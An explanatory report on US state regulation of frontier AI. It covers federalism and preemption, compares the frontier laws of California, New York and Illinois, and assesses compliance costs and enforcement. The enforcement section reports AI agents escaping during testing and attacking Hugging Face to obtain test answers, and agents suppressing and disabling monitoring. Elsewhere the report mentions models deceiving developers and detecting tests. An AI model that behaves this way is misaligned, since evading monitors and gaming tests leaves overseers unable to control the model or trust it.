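# State and Provincial Regulation of AI and Its Effect on Safety Enforcement

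## What is divided when states oversee AI separately?

In a federal country, such as the United States, Germany, India or Nigeria, the constitution gives lawmaking power both to a national government and to governments one level below it. Germany calls these lower-level governments Länder and the other three countries call them states, but "state" can stand for all of them. The drafters of the four constitutions, the newest of which dates from 1999, did not have artificial intelligence in mind, so each country has had to work out which level of government may regulate it. The answer is still disputed in the United States.

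The American dispute matters most for safety, because American companies build most of the world's most capable AI models. California and other states have passed laws to reduce the danger that such models will cause deaths or damage on a large scale, but Congress has not. Supporters of a single national standard expect dozens of separate overseers to produce confusion and evasion, while supporters of state power expect better rules and a second line of defence. Regulating AI involves at least three powers, though both camps tend to talk about it as a single power that a government either has or lacks.

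### Making rules, supervising and punishing

Requiring AI companies to report serious incidents involves three jobs, which need not be done at the same level of government. A legislature has to write the rule and set the deadline. An agency has to receive the reports, read them and notice when one is missing. If a company fails to report, someone has to take it to court. In the United States, this is usually an attorney general, the chief law officer of a state or of the federal government.

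The law professors Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in The Regulatory Review's *How to Improve Allocations of Regulatory Authority*, divide the work of regulators even more finely, into funding, research, planning, standard-setting, permitting, inspection and enforcement, among others. They argue that an arrangement that suits one of these jobs may suit another badly, and that lawmakers routinely miss this. They also separate three questions that people conflate: whether authority is central or scattered, whether agencies' powers overlap or are distinct, and whether agencies must coordinate or can act alone.

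American environmental law shows how arbitrary the choice of which government sets standards can be. Under the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, a federal agency set national limits on air pollutants. Two years later, Congress told the states to set their own standards for water quality. In *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, the economist Oates (2001) could find no clear reason for treating air and water differently. He noted that states commonly implement national standards, but held that decentralisation means little unless they also control how strict the standards are. This is open to doubt where breaches are hard to see, because only companies that would have complied anyway will follow a strict rule if no one inspects them.

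Europe and the United States divide AI oversight in nearly opposite ways. The EU's AI Act is one rulebook for every member country, but in Germany several bodies enforce the law on AI. The Federal Network Agency became the central market surveillance authority (the enforcer of product rules) on 29 July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen* argues that the data protection authorities matter more for most German companies that use AI. Most of those authorities belong to the Länder (states). The United States has multiple state rulebooks and no federal one above them.

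### Who holds a power that nobody listed

Constitutions list and assign some powers, such as defence and currency. The powers left off the list, called residual powers, go by default to the states in the United States, Germany and Nigeria, and to the national government in India. No list mentions AI, but the default does not settle who may regulate it, because a listed power can be broad enough to cover AI. For example, the US Congress may regulate commerce between states, which includes the sale of an AI model in all fifty.

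Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, argues that as a rule of thumb, American states have the strongest claim over problems that are local and touch their "police power", the power to protect residents' health, safety and welfare, while the federal government has the strongest claim over interstate commerce and national security. By that test, he thinks, the development of the most capable models would ideally be mainly a federal matter. He adds that nobody can settle the whole division in advance, since for electricity and aviation it took decades of statutes and court rulings that responded to changes in the technology.

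### Floors and ceilings

Often both levels of government have the power to act, and both use it. National law can then displace state law, which is called preemption. In the United States, preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes two kinds. Congress can preempt expressly, by stating in a statute which state laws it displaces. Courts can also find that preemption is implied, either because federal regulation is so thorough that it fills the whole field, as in nuclear safety, or because the state law conflicts with federal law.

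Suppose a state requires AI companies to report serious incidents within 3 days, and the national legislature then passes a law that allows 15 days.

If the national law is a floor, it sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. Companies must still report within 3 days in that state and within 15 elsewhere, and a state that allowed 30 days would lose its rule. According to a Duke University guide (2022), drafters get this result by combining an express preemption clause with a savings clause, which preserves stricter state laws. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which overrides weaker state pollution standards but leaves more protective ones in place. If the national law is a ceiling, its 15-day deadline applies everywhere and overrides the 3-day rule.

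Congress might also pass the 15-day rule without saying whether it overrides shorter state deadlines. A company could obey both laws by reporting on day 3, but a court would still have to decide whether the state's deadline obstructs what Congress wanted, for instance because Congress chose 15 days to give companies time to investigate. Even an express preemption clause does not settle the question. The Congressional Research Service notes that in a 2000 case about car safety, the Supreme Court held that a federal statute and its regulations impliedly preempted lawsuits that the statute's own preemption clause did not.

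A harsher option is for the federal government to set no deadline and forbid the states to set one. The US House of Representatives passed roughly that for AI in May 2025, as a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, as Hung (2026) recounts in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*. Congress had already preempted state law without replacing it in 1978, when it barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while cutting back its own rules on the same subjects. But that law left most state aviation law alone, and Bullock regards the AI ban as unprecedented because it was very broad and offered no federal rules in place of the state laws.

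Buzbee (2007) argues in *Asymmetrical Regulation* that floors and ceilings differ in more than direction, because a ceiling places the whole decision in one institution at one time. If the 15-day deadline turns out to be too slow, for instance because thieves can use a stolen model within a week, a floor lets any state correct the mistake for its own residents, while a ceiling makes everyone wait for Congress. Buzbee also gives the free-market reply that certainty is the whole purpose of a ceiling, since companies can plan around one rule. Floors can be rigid too. If a state's 3-day deadline is so short that companies file worthless reports, the national law gives nobody outside that state a way to relax it.

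The Clean Air Act is one intermediate design. As Camacho and Glicksman describe it, the Act bars states from setting exhaust standards for new cars but lets California apply for permission to set stricter ones, which other states may then adopt. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards, and one state can still go further than the federal government.

### Why frontier models are a different case

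US state laws and federal bills define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws address catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that specified kinds of model behaviour or misuse will cause 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Software that screens job applicants poses a much more local problem than frontier models do. Thousands of employers use it, and when it discriminates, the rejected applicant and the employer are usually in the same state. Chatbots are less local, since many companies build them on another company's model, but a harmed user still lives in a particular state and is covered by its consumer law. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and each offers much the same model everywhere, so a dangerous flaw is present in every state at once. Theft of a model can also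 cause harm in another state. For example, a thief could copy a model in California and use it to attack a power grid in Ohio.

The standard economic argument for leaving policy to the states comes from Oates. People in different places want different things from government, so a single national level of any service suits some of them badly. For this reason, Oates (1982), in *The New Federalism*, saw a compelling case for local provision of services such as policing and refuse collection. His Decentralization Theorem holds that if the benefits and costs of a policy stay inside each state, and running it centrally saves no money, then letting each state choose the level best for its residents leaves people at least as well off as any uniform level would, and usually better off.

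In a 2001 paper, Oates described three cases of pollution. Let Qᵢ be environmental quality in place i, eᵢ the emissions there, and E the nation's total emissions.

- Qᵢ = g(eᵢ): quality depends only on local emissions, as with drinking water. Each place should set its own standard.
- Qᵢ = f(E): only the national total matters, and a ton released anywhere has the same effect. Climate change is the model case, and central standards are in order.
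- Qᵢ = h(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ): the pattern of emissions across all places matters, as when smoke drifts over a border. This is the most common case. It calls for some central intervention, though in general not for one uniform standard.

If the formulas are applied to AI harms instead of emissions, hiring software is close to the first and catastrophic risk from frontier models is close to the second. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, a later review by Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), describes a model with a similar result, in which decentralisation works better when spillovers between places are weak and centralisation works better when they are strong.

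This theory does not settle the matter, for two reasons. First, emissions come from many sources, so one strict state cuts only its own share, whereas a state with legal power over the few frontier developers could reduce the risk for the whole country. Second, the theory compares state rules with a sensible national rule, but where no national rule exists, the alternative to state oversight is no oversight.

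### What enforcement takes

A safety rule changes what a company does only if several things are in place, and a failure at any of them can be enough to defeat it. With incident reporting as the example:

1. **A duty.** The law obliges the company to do something definite. "Report the theft of a model within 3 days" is a duty that a court can apply; "develop AI responsibly" hardly is.
2. **Information.** Officials find out what happened. The evidence is on the developer's own computers, so they depend on the company's reports, on whistleblowers or on a right to inspect.
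3. **Expertise.** Somebody in government can read the report and tell a minor fault from the first sign of a disaster.
4. **Authority to act.** The agency has legal power over this company and this conduct, and no higher law has taken that power away.
5. **A sanction that matters.** The penalty outweighs what the company gains by disobeying. A $1 million fine is 0.01% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion.

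Dividing oversight affects these steps differently. It can multiply duties and let penalties accumulate. A report sent to one state may never reach the others, and scarce experts are spread over more offices. But division is not always the reason a step is weak. Camacho and Glicksman's earlier article *Functional Government in 3-D* (2014) notes that a programme's success depends not only on how governments allocate authority but also on money and expertise, and a national regulator can be short of both.

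### Escape, learning and gaps

Three claims about divided oversight recur. They are compatible with one another, and each could hold for some rules and fail for others.

People who fear escape are worried about regulatory arbitrage, in which a company arranges where or how it does business so that weaker rules apply. The company doesn't have to move. Oates observed in 1982, writing about taxes, that the mere threat of relocation restrains state and local governments. If AI companies are escaping this way, they should be moving headquarters or staff out of strict states, withholding products there, or winning weaker bills by threatening to do either. The last is the hardest to detect, because a company whose threat works doesn't need to carry it out.

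Theory does not settle whether competition between states will weaken standards. In the simplest models that Oates surveys, competition between small governments for business leads to efficient standards, but standards can be too lax when governments have limited tax tools or act strategically against their neighbours. The outcome also depends on what triggers the rule. A company can escape a location-based rule by moving its operations, but it can escape a market-based rule, which applies because it serves customers in the state, only by giving up those customers. Camacho and Glicksman point out that enough states adopted California's car standards to create a market that manufacturers could not ignore. If frontier AI resembles cars, companies will probably stay and apply the strictest state's rule everywhere.

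The claim that states learn from one another has a famous source in Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, the 1932 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a 1925 Oklahoma law requiring a licence to sell ice. Brandeis wrote that a single courageous state may "serve as a laboratory" and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Hung makes the same case for AI, and objects to the proposed ten-year ban partly because it would have ended the experiments. If the claim is right, laws should spread from state to state (policy diffusion) and improve as later legislatures fix the problems in earlier laws. Spread alone is weak evidence of learning, because lobbyists can promote the same text in several states. Brandeis's condition that experiments pose no risk to the rest of the country is also harder to meet for frontier models than for ice,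 because the damage from one state's weak rule may fall elsewhere.

The third worry is that divided oversight may leave gaps. *Functional Government in 3-D* warns that when authority is scattered and its boundaries are unclear, all the agencies may ignore a problem that any one of them could have handled. The sign of a gap is a specific danger, such as sabotage by a model that a company uses only internally, that no government has a legal duty to address and no official monitors.

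Defenders of state power such as Camacho and Glicksman argue instead that overlapping authority is a safety net, because a second regulator can act when the first is idle or too close to the industry. The Congressional Research Service reports a similar argument from opponents of broad preemption, that lawsuits in state courts can deal with harms no agency foresaw. If they are right, gaps should occur mostly where each government has a separate area of responsibility or assumes that another is in charge, and should be rare where two governments can act against the same company. A gap also counts against divided oversight only if a single national regulator would have closed it.

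## What do US state laws demand of frontier developers, and what do the differences cost?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed specifically at frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier*, a report by the American Enterprise Institute think tank dated 22 October 2026, counted only those three.

California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment replacing its text on 27 March 2026, according to a Wiley law firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims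 to mitigate risks*). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some of its duties start a year later. The number of these laws that developers must obey will therefore rise from one in December 2026 to three in January.

Massachusetts could be next, since its Senate passed a stricter proposal in July 2026. Virginia considered licensing outside organisations to assess frontier developers but enacted only a law to study the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

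### Three laws from one template

The official texts are the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Large parts of them match almost word for word, partly because New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, as indicated by the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

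Each law binds two groups of companies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model but has little revenue would have to publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework.

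All three states also define catastrophic risk the same way. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage must come from a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The model must also do one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

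The laws mainly require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the same ten subjects in each state, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, how it responds, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages risk from models that only its own staff use.

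Developers write their own thresholds and procedures, and no state tells them which capabilities are too dangerous to release or which safeguards are good enough. But if a developer ignores what it wrote, that is a violation the state's attorney general can take to court. This makes it fairly easy for three states to agree, since each enforces whatever the company wrote. It also means that officials have little to enforce if a company's framework is vague.

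A frontier developer must also publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Leading companies already publish similar documents, usually called system cards, and all three laws accept a system card that contains the required information.

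| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish, follow, review yearly | Same | Same, from 2028 |
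| Release-time report | At or before release | Same | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries |
| Risk summaries on internal use | Every 3 months, or a reasonable schedule of the developer's choice | Every 3 months, or a schedule the state office agrees to | Every 3 months, or a schedule the state agency agrees to |
| Incident report | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general |
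| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | No retaliation; anonymous internal channel | None in this Act | No retaliation; anonymous internal channel |
| Registration and fees | None | Statement every 2 years; share of running costs | Statement every year; share of running costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

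The largest difference is Illinois's audit requirement. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the three laws otherwise "very similar" in scope and substance. Each year a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in it and show the auditor its unredacted documents. The auditor reports on whether the company substantially complied with its framework and transparency duties, where it departed from them, and how sound its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, but does not have to judge whether the model is dangerous. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the audit requirement's late start gives the field about a year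 and a half to develop people who can do this work.

The Illinois framework duty begins in 2028, but the clause on release-time reports has no start date of its own, so on its face that clause applies from 1 January 2027. For a year, large developers would have to summarise risk assessments under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This matters less than it might because California already requires a framework.

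California and Illinois both forbid developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and both require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on their state's general whistleblower law. In California, once an employee has shown that a report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

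All three states require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but their penalty clauses for failing to report cover only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under these clauses.

### A stolen model in March 2027

The three laws look most inconsistent in their deadlines. Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco offers its model in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its security staff discover that someone has copied the weights of its newest model.

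Under the incident rules, the company does not yet have to report anything to any of the three states. Each law counts unauthorised access to weights, or theft of them, as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The other kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A theft that has caused no death or injury fits none of these categories. Because all three laws contain the same condition, this gap cannot be blamed on divided oversight. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would not require actual harm.

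Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Wednesday 10 March the company learns that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital's computers, and that the attack hurt patients. The theft is now a critical safety incident, and several legal deadlines start to run.

- **By 9 a.m. on Thursday 11 March (24 hours).** If the incident still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, for instance because the attack is continuing, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. All three laws contain this duty.
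- **By 9 a.m. on Saturday 13 March (72 hours).** The company must report to New York's office in the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general.
- **By Thursday 25 March (15 days).** The company must report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

A company that sends all its reports by Saturday morning meets every deadline, even on a stricter reading of California's law, under which the 15 days would run from the discovery of the theft on 1 March to 16 March. The required contents are also nearly the same, so one document can go to four offices. Each state requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The 24-hour warning is separate, and a careful company would not treat a call to the police as a substitute for the later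 filings.

The reporting periods start at slightly different points. California counts from the discovery of the incident. Illinois counts from when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, and New York counts from that point or from a firm determination. If the company hears on 8 March that the hospital attackers probably used its model, the 72 hours may already be running in Illinois and New York, while its lawyers could argue that it has not yet discovered an incident under California's law. The safe course is to count from the first reasonable suspicion and report everywhere within three days. In effect, the company then follows the fastest states' deadline in California too. Some of these early reports will turn out to be incomplete, but all three laws allow a company to amend a report later.

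### The case against a patchwork

Developers were complaining about inconsistent state rules before any of the three laws had passed. In March 2025, companies sent the White House their suggestions for a national AI plan. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states and asked for relief from them for companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, arguing that this is properly a federal matter and that the country needs one framework centred on national security.

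This position has some merit. A developer can't sensibly train one model for New York and another for California, so a single strict state may end up setting the rule for everyone. Developers also need lawyers to compare each new law with the others, and even identically worded laws can come to mean different things once different agencies and courts interpret them.

Since then, the legislatures have mostly converged. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "essentially a national framework", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three laws share one core template. Both law firms advise companies and have no obvious reason to understate the work of complying. A third firm's alert, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and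 colleagues, 2026), instead describes the Illinois Act as adding to an "emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws". That description is right for state AI laws as a whole, but it is hard to reconcile with the texts of the three frontier laws.

OpenAI's position has shifted accordingly. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company wanted states to adopt a uniform standard in line with Illinois's law. It now objected to a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would have outside organisations assess the catastrophic risks of leading developers' frontier models at least once every 120 days and publish the findings. The proposal would not let the state use those findings to stop development. In August, neither the House nor the governor had yet agreed to it.

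Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". He compared Illinois's audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and he compared the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the dangers legislators fear.

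The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is separate from the complaint that the Massachusetts proposal is too strict. If all fifty states copied the proposal word for word, the confusion would disappear, but OpenAI would still have to allow detailed inspections three times a year. Its objection to those inspections would apply equally to a federal law with the same contents. The objection may be a good one, since delaying a model that finds and fixes software flaws could leave hospitals or power companies exposed for longer. But it supports moving the decision to Washington only if one expects Washington to choose a weaker rule.

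Only some frontier developers are demanding uniformity. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has urged states to pass stricter rules while there is no federal standard, and called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country".

A better argument for the patchwork complaint is that none of the three laws lets a company satisfy its duties by complying with another state's law. A company that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours also has to file in Illinois. All three laws do let a company satisfy some duties by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if one comes to exist and the state officially accepts it. In California and New York, this covers incident reports. In Illinois, it can cover the whole Act, provided the federal standard also requires audits.

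Dealing with three states instead of one takes a developer a few extra emails. The extra work could grow if ten states each required an audit. If their laws matched, one auditor could do a single audit and send the report to all ten states. If each state defined the audit differently, or accepted only auditors it had approved, the developer might need ten audits.

The laws may not stay aligned. New York's office may adopt regulations and consider extra reporting requirements. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations and the other two states did not, some developers would have duties in Illinois and New York but none in California. Those developers could manage the difference by following the broader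 rule. Compliance would be harder if one state required something that another prohibited, but the current laws contain no such conflict.

### Putting a price on the differences

A developer that complies with California's law already does most of what New York and Illinois require. It has a framework, assesses its models before release, publishes the results, and has a way to notice and report incidents. New York also requires it to meet a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, file a registration statement every two years, pay a share of the oversight office's running costs, and get the office's agreement before sending internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Illinois adds an audit, yearly registration, a share of running costs, and machine-readable summaries.

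Each developer's share of the cost of New York's office could be noticeable, because so few companies will pay for it. If the office cost $5 million a year and five developers paid equally, each would owe $1 million. That equals the maximum fine for a first violation, but it is only 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller percentage for the leading developers.

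The debate over preemption also features much larger cost estimates, mostly from privacy law. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank. It estimated that if all 50 states passed their own privacy laws, the laws would cost businesses outside the states that passed them $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. Small businesses would bear $20 billion to $23 billion of the yearly total. The estimate includes lost economic efficiency as well as compliance spending.

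This figure is of very little use for estimating the cost of frontier laws. It is based on a scenario in which every state passes a privacy law, though only California, Virginia and Colorado had passed comprehensive ones at the time. It also includes costs that businesses would face under a single national law of the same strictness, so it does not measure the cost of the differences alone. Most importantly, frontier laws apply to only a handful of developers, far fewer than the vast number of ordinary businesses that hold customer data and are subject to privacy laws.

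The total cost of complying with a state law depends heavily on how many firms it covers. In a 2019 estimate for California's Department of Justice, Berkeley Economic Advising and Research put the initial cost of complying with the state's 2018 privacy law at about $55 billion. It multiplied an assumed cost per firm, rising from $50,000 for firms with fewer than 20 employees to $2 million for those with more than 500, by the number of firms of each size. If a frontier law applied to ten developers and also cost each of them $2 million at the outset, the industry's initial cost would be $20 million. If all 50 states passed such a law and the developers could reuse none of their work, the total would be $1 billion, or $100 million per developer.

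The $2 million figure may be too low, because frontier developers have highly paid staff and Illinois requires a specialised audit. At ten times that amount, 50 separate laws would cost each developer $1 billion, a tenth of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. The industry's fear therefore has some basis if the 50 laws have nothing in common. But the three existing laws have nearly everything in common, so a developer that paid the full cost of complying with the first would pay only for the additional requirements in the second and third.

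The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act estimated that meeting the Act's requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. High-risk systems include software for screening job applicants, and the assessment priced a single set of rules for the whole of Europe. Its estimate can suggest what a rule costs a seller of ordinary AI products, but it doesn't show how much more a frontier developer pays when New York's rule differs from California's.

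Delay would probably cost frontier developers more than paperwork does, since they compete to release new models within weeks of one another. None of the three laws makes a company wait for official approval of a model. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer from operating there without a current registration statement, but the statement concerns the company's ownership and contacts, and one statement covers all its models. If a later law made developers wait for approval, and several states ran their own reviews on different timetables, the differences could quickly become expensive.

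### The far larger mass of other AI laws

People who call state AI regulation a patchwork usually cite the large number of bills. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that all 50 states considered AI legislation in 2025 and that 38 of them adopted or enacted about 100 measures. California alone enacted more than a dozen AI laws that year, including SB 53, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

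Hardly any of these measures concern catastrophic risk, and many, such as Virginia's study, put no duty on AI developers. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists another batch, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. One measure requires public universities to create AI training for students and staff. Another requires gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check the genetic material they ship. It may do more to prevent biological attacks than some AI laws, but it applies to a different industry. Counting such laws toward the burden on frontier developers is misleading.

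States differ more in the areas where they have passed the most laws. In 2025, for example, California and New York both passed laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's law requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. California's requires a three-hour reminder only for users the company knows to be minors. A company can satisfy both requirements by reminding everyone, but changing the product cannot remove the difference in enforcement. California lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

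Hiring rules vary more. Since 2023, New York City has required an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools within the year before use. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited AI use that has a discriminatory effect on workers and applicants and required employers to give notice, but does not require an audit. Colorado wrote a broader law against algorithmic discrimination. One of California's new laws forbids employers to rely only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. An employer with staff in several of these places needs different paperwork for each, whereas a single incident report about a stolen model can satisfy several laws.

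The same is starting to happen with other subjects. California will require employers to disclose when an AI system has caused a mass layoff. Connecticut already requires employers that issue mass layoff notices to tell its Labor Department whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI. California's governor also lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks that identify AI-generated material, and changes to civil and criminal law on deepfakes. A company that edits or distributes images nationally has to check each state's definitions.

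Estimates like the one for privacy laws are more relevant here, because these rules apply to thousands of employers and software companies, many of them small. But the harms are also more local, which strengthens the case for letting states choose for themselves. The draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would do little for these companies. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, it would suspend for three years only state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and would leave in place laws on how companies offer and use AI systems. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would probably be the most affected, although they differ from one another far less than the laws on chatbots and hiring that would survive.

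## Can a US state enforce its frontier AI law?

California's SB 53 is the only state frontier AI law yet in force, so nearly all the evidence comes from California. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a penalty or lawsuit under SB 53. California has sued OpenAI over how it tests its most capable models, but under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. A state can evidently take a frontier developer to court, but it is less clear that SB 53 has made this easier.

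### What officials get to see

Developers publish their safety frameworks and the reports they write when releasing a model, but they send incident reports and summaries about internal use privately to California's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals mostly with disasters such as fires and earthquakes. Employees who see a catastrophic danger can report it to the attorney general.

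All of this private material is exempt from California's public records law, according to the statute's text on the legal database CounselStack, so journalists and researchers can't demand copies. Officials may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after weighing the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. That list does not clearly include regulators in other states, so California may not be able to send New York an alarming report about a model.

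There are good reasons for secrecy. An incident report may describe a security hole that nobody has fixed yet, and companies will probably be franker if competitors can't read what they write. But secrecy also means outsiders can't tell whether the emergency office did anything with a report.

ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) explains that from 1 January 2027, the emergency office must produce a yearly public report on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must produce one on employees' reports. Both will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so they should show roughly how many reports came in and what they were about, but not which companies were involved. A total of zero could mean that nothing went wrong, that companies hid what went wrong, or that what went wrong didn't legally count.

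The best-known AI incident of 2026 did not legally count as one. In July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models, about 700 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision) got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that they accessed five customer datasets.

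Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and there is no report that the attack hurt anyone. The emergency office's first annual report could therefore omit it. A legislature could close this gap by changing the definition. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same attack was reportable under European law. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI made this request in August, having earlier opposed the law.

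A better definition would not help with incidents that the developer fails to notice. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the company reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. SB 53 gives officials no right to inspect a developer's systems, so they will usually know less than the developer, which may itself know little.

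California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can demand documents, but this has worked only partly. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. OpenAI then acknowledged to his office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though it had made only 27 incidents public. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company refused to give details of all these incidents and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with his office. Even if Bonta's account is right, he obtained a count of incidents that SB 53's reporting rules had not produced.

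In its November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which government bodies are supposed to check. The report concludes that California still needs to improve its ability to assess companies and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

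### Who reads it

The emergency office will not need many people to read the reports. If ten large developers each sent a risk summary every three months, the office would receive 40 a year, or fewer than one a week. Judging whether to believe them is harder. If a company reports that it tested a model for sabotage and found none, someone in the office needs to know how such tests can fail, for example because the model detected that it was being tested, and what to ask for next.

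California is hiring technical staff, but the scale is unclear. Bonta announced plans in late 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to the law firm alert *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). By February 2026 he was building an AI accountability program, he told Reuters (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026), and The Standard's version of the story quotes him saying his office was "beefing up" its expertise. None of these accounts gives a headcount or a budget. The closest indication of scale is the complaint against OpenAI, whose first page lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. They presumably have other cases too, and OpenAI can afford many more lawyers.

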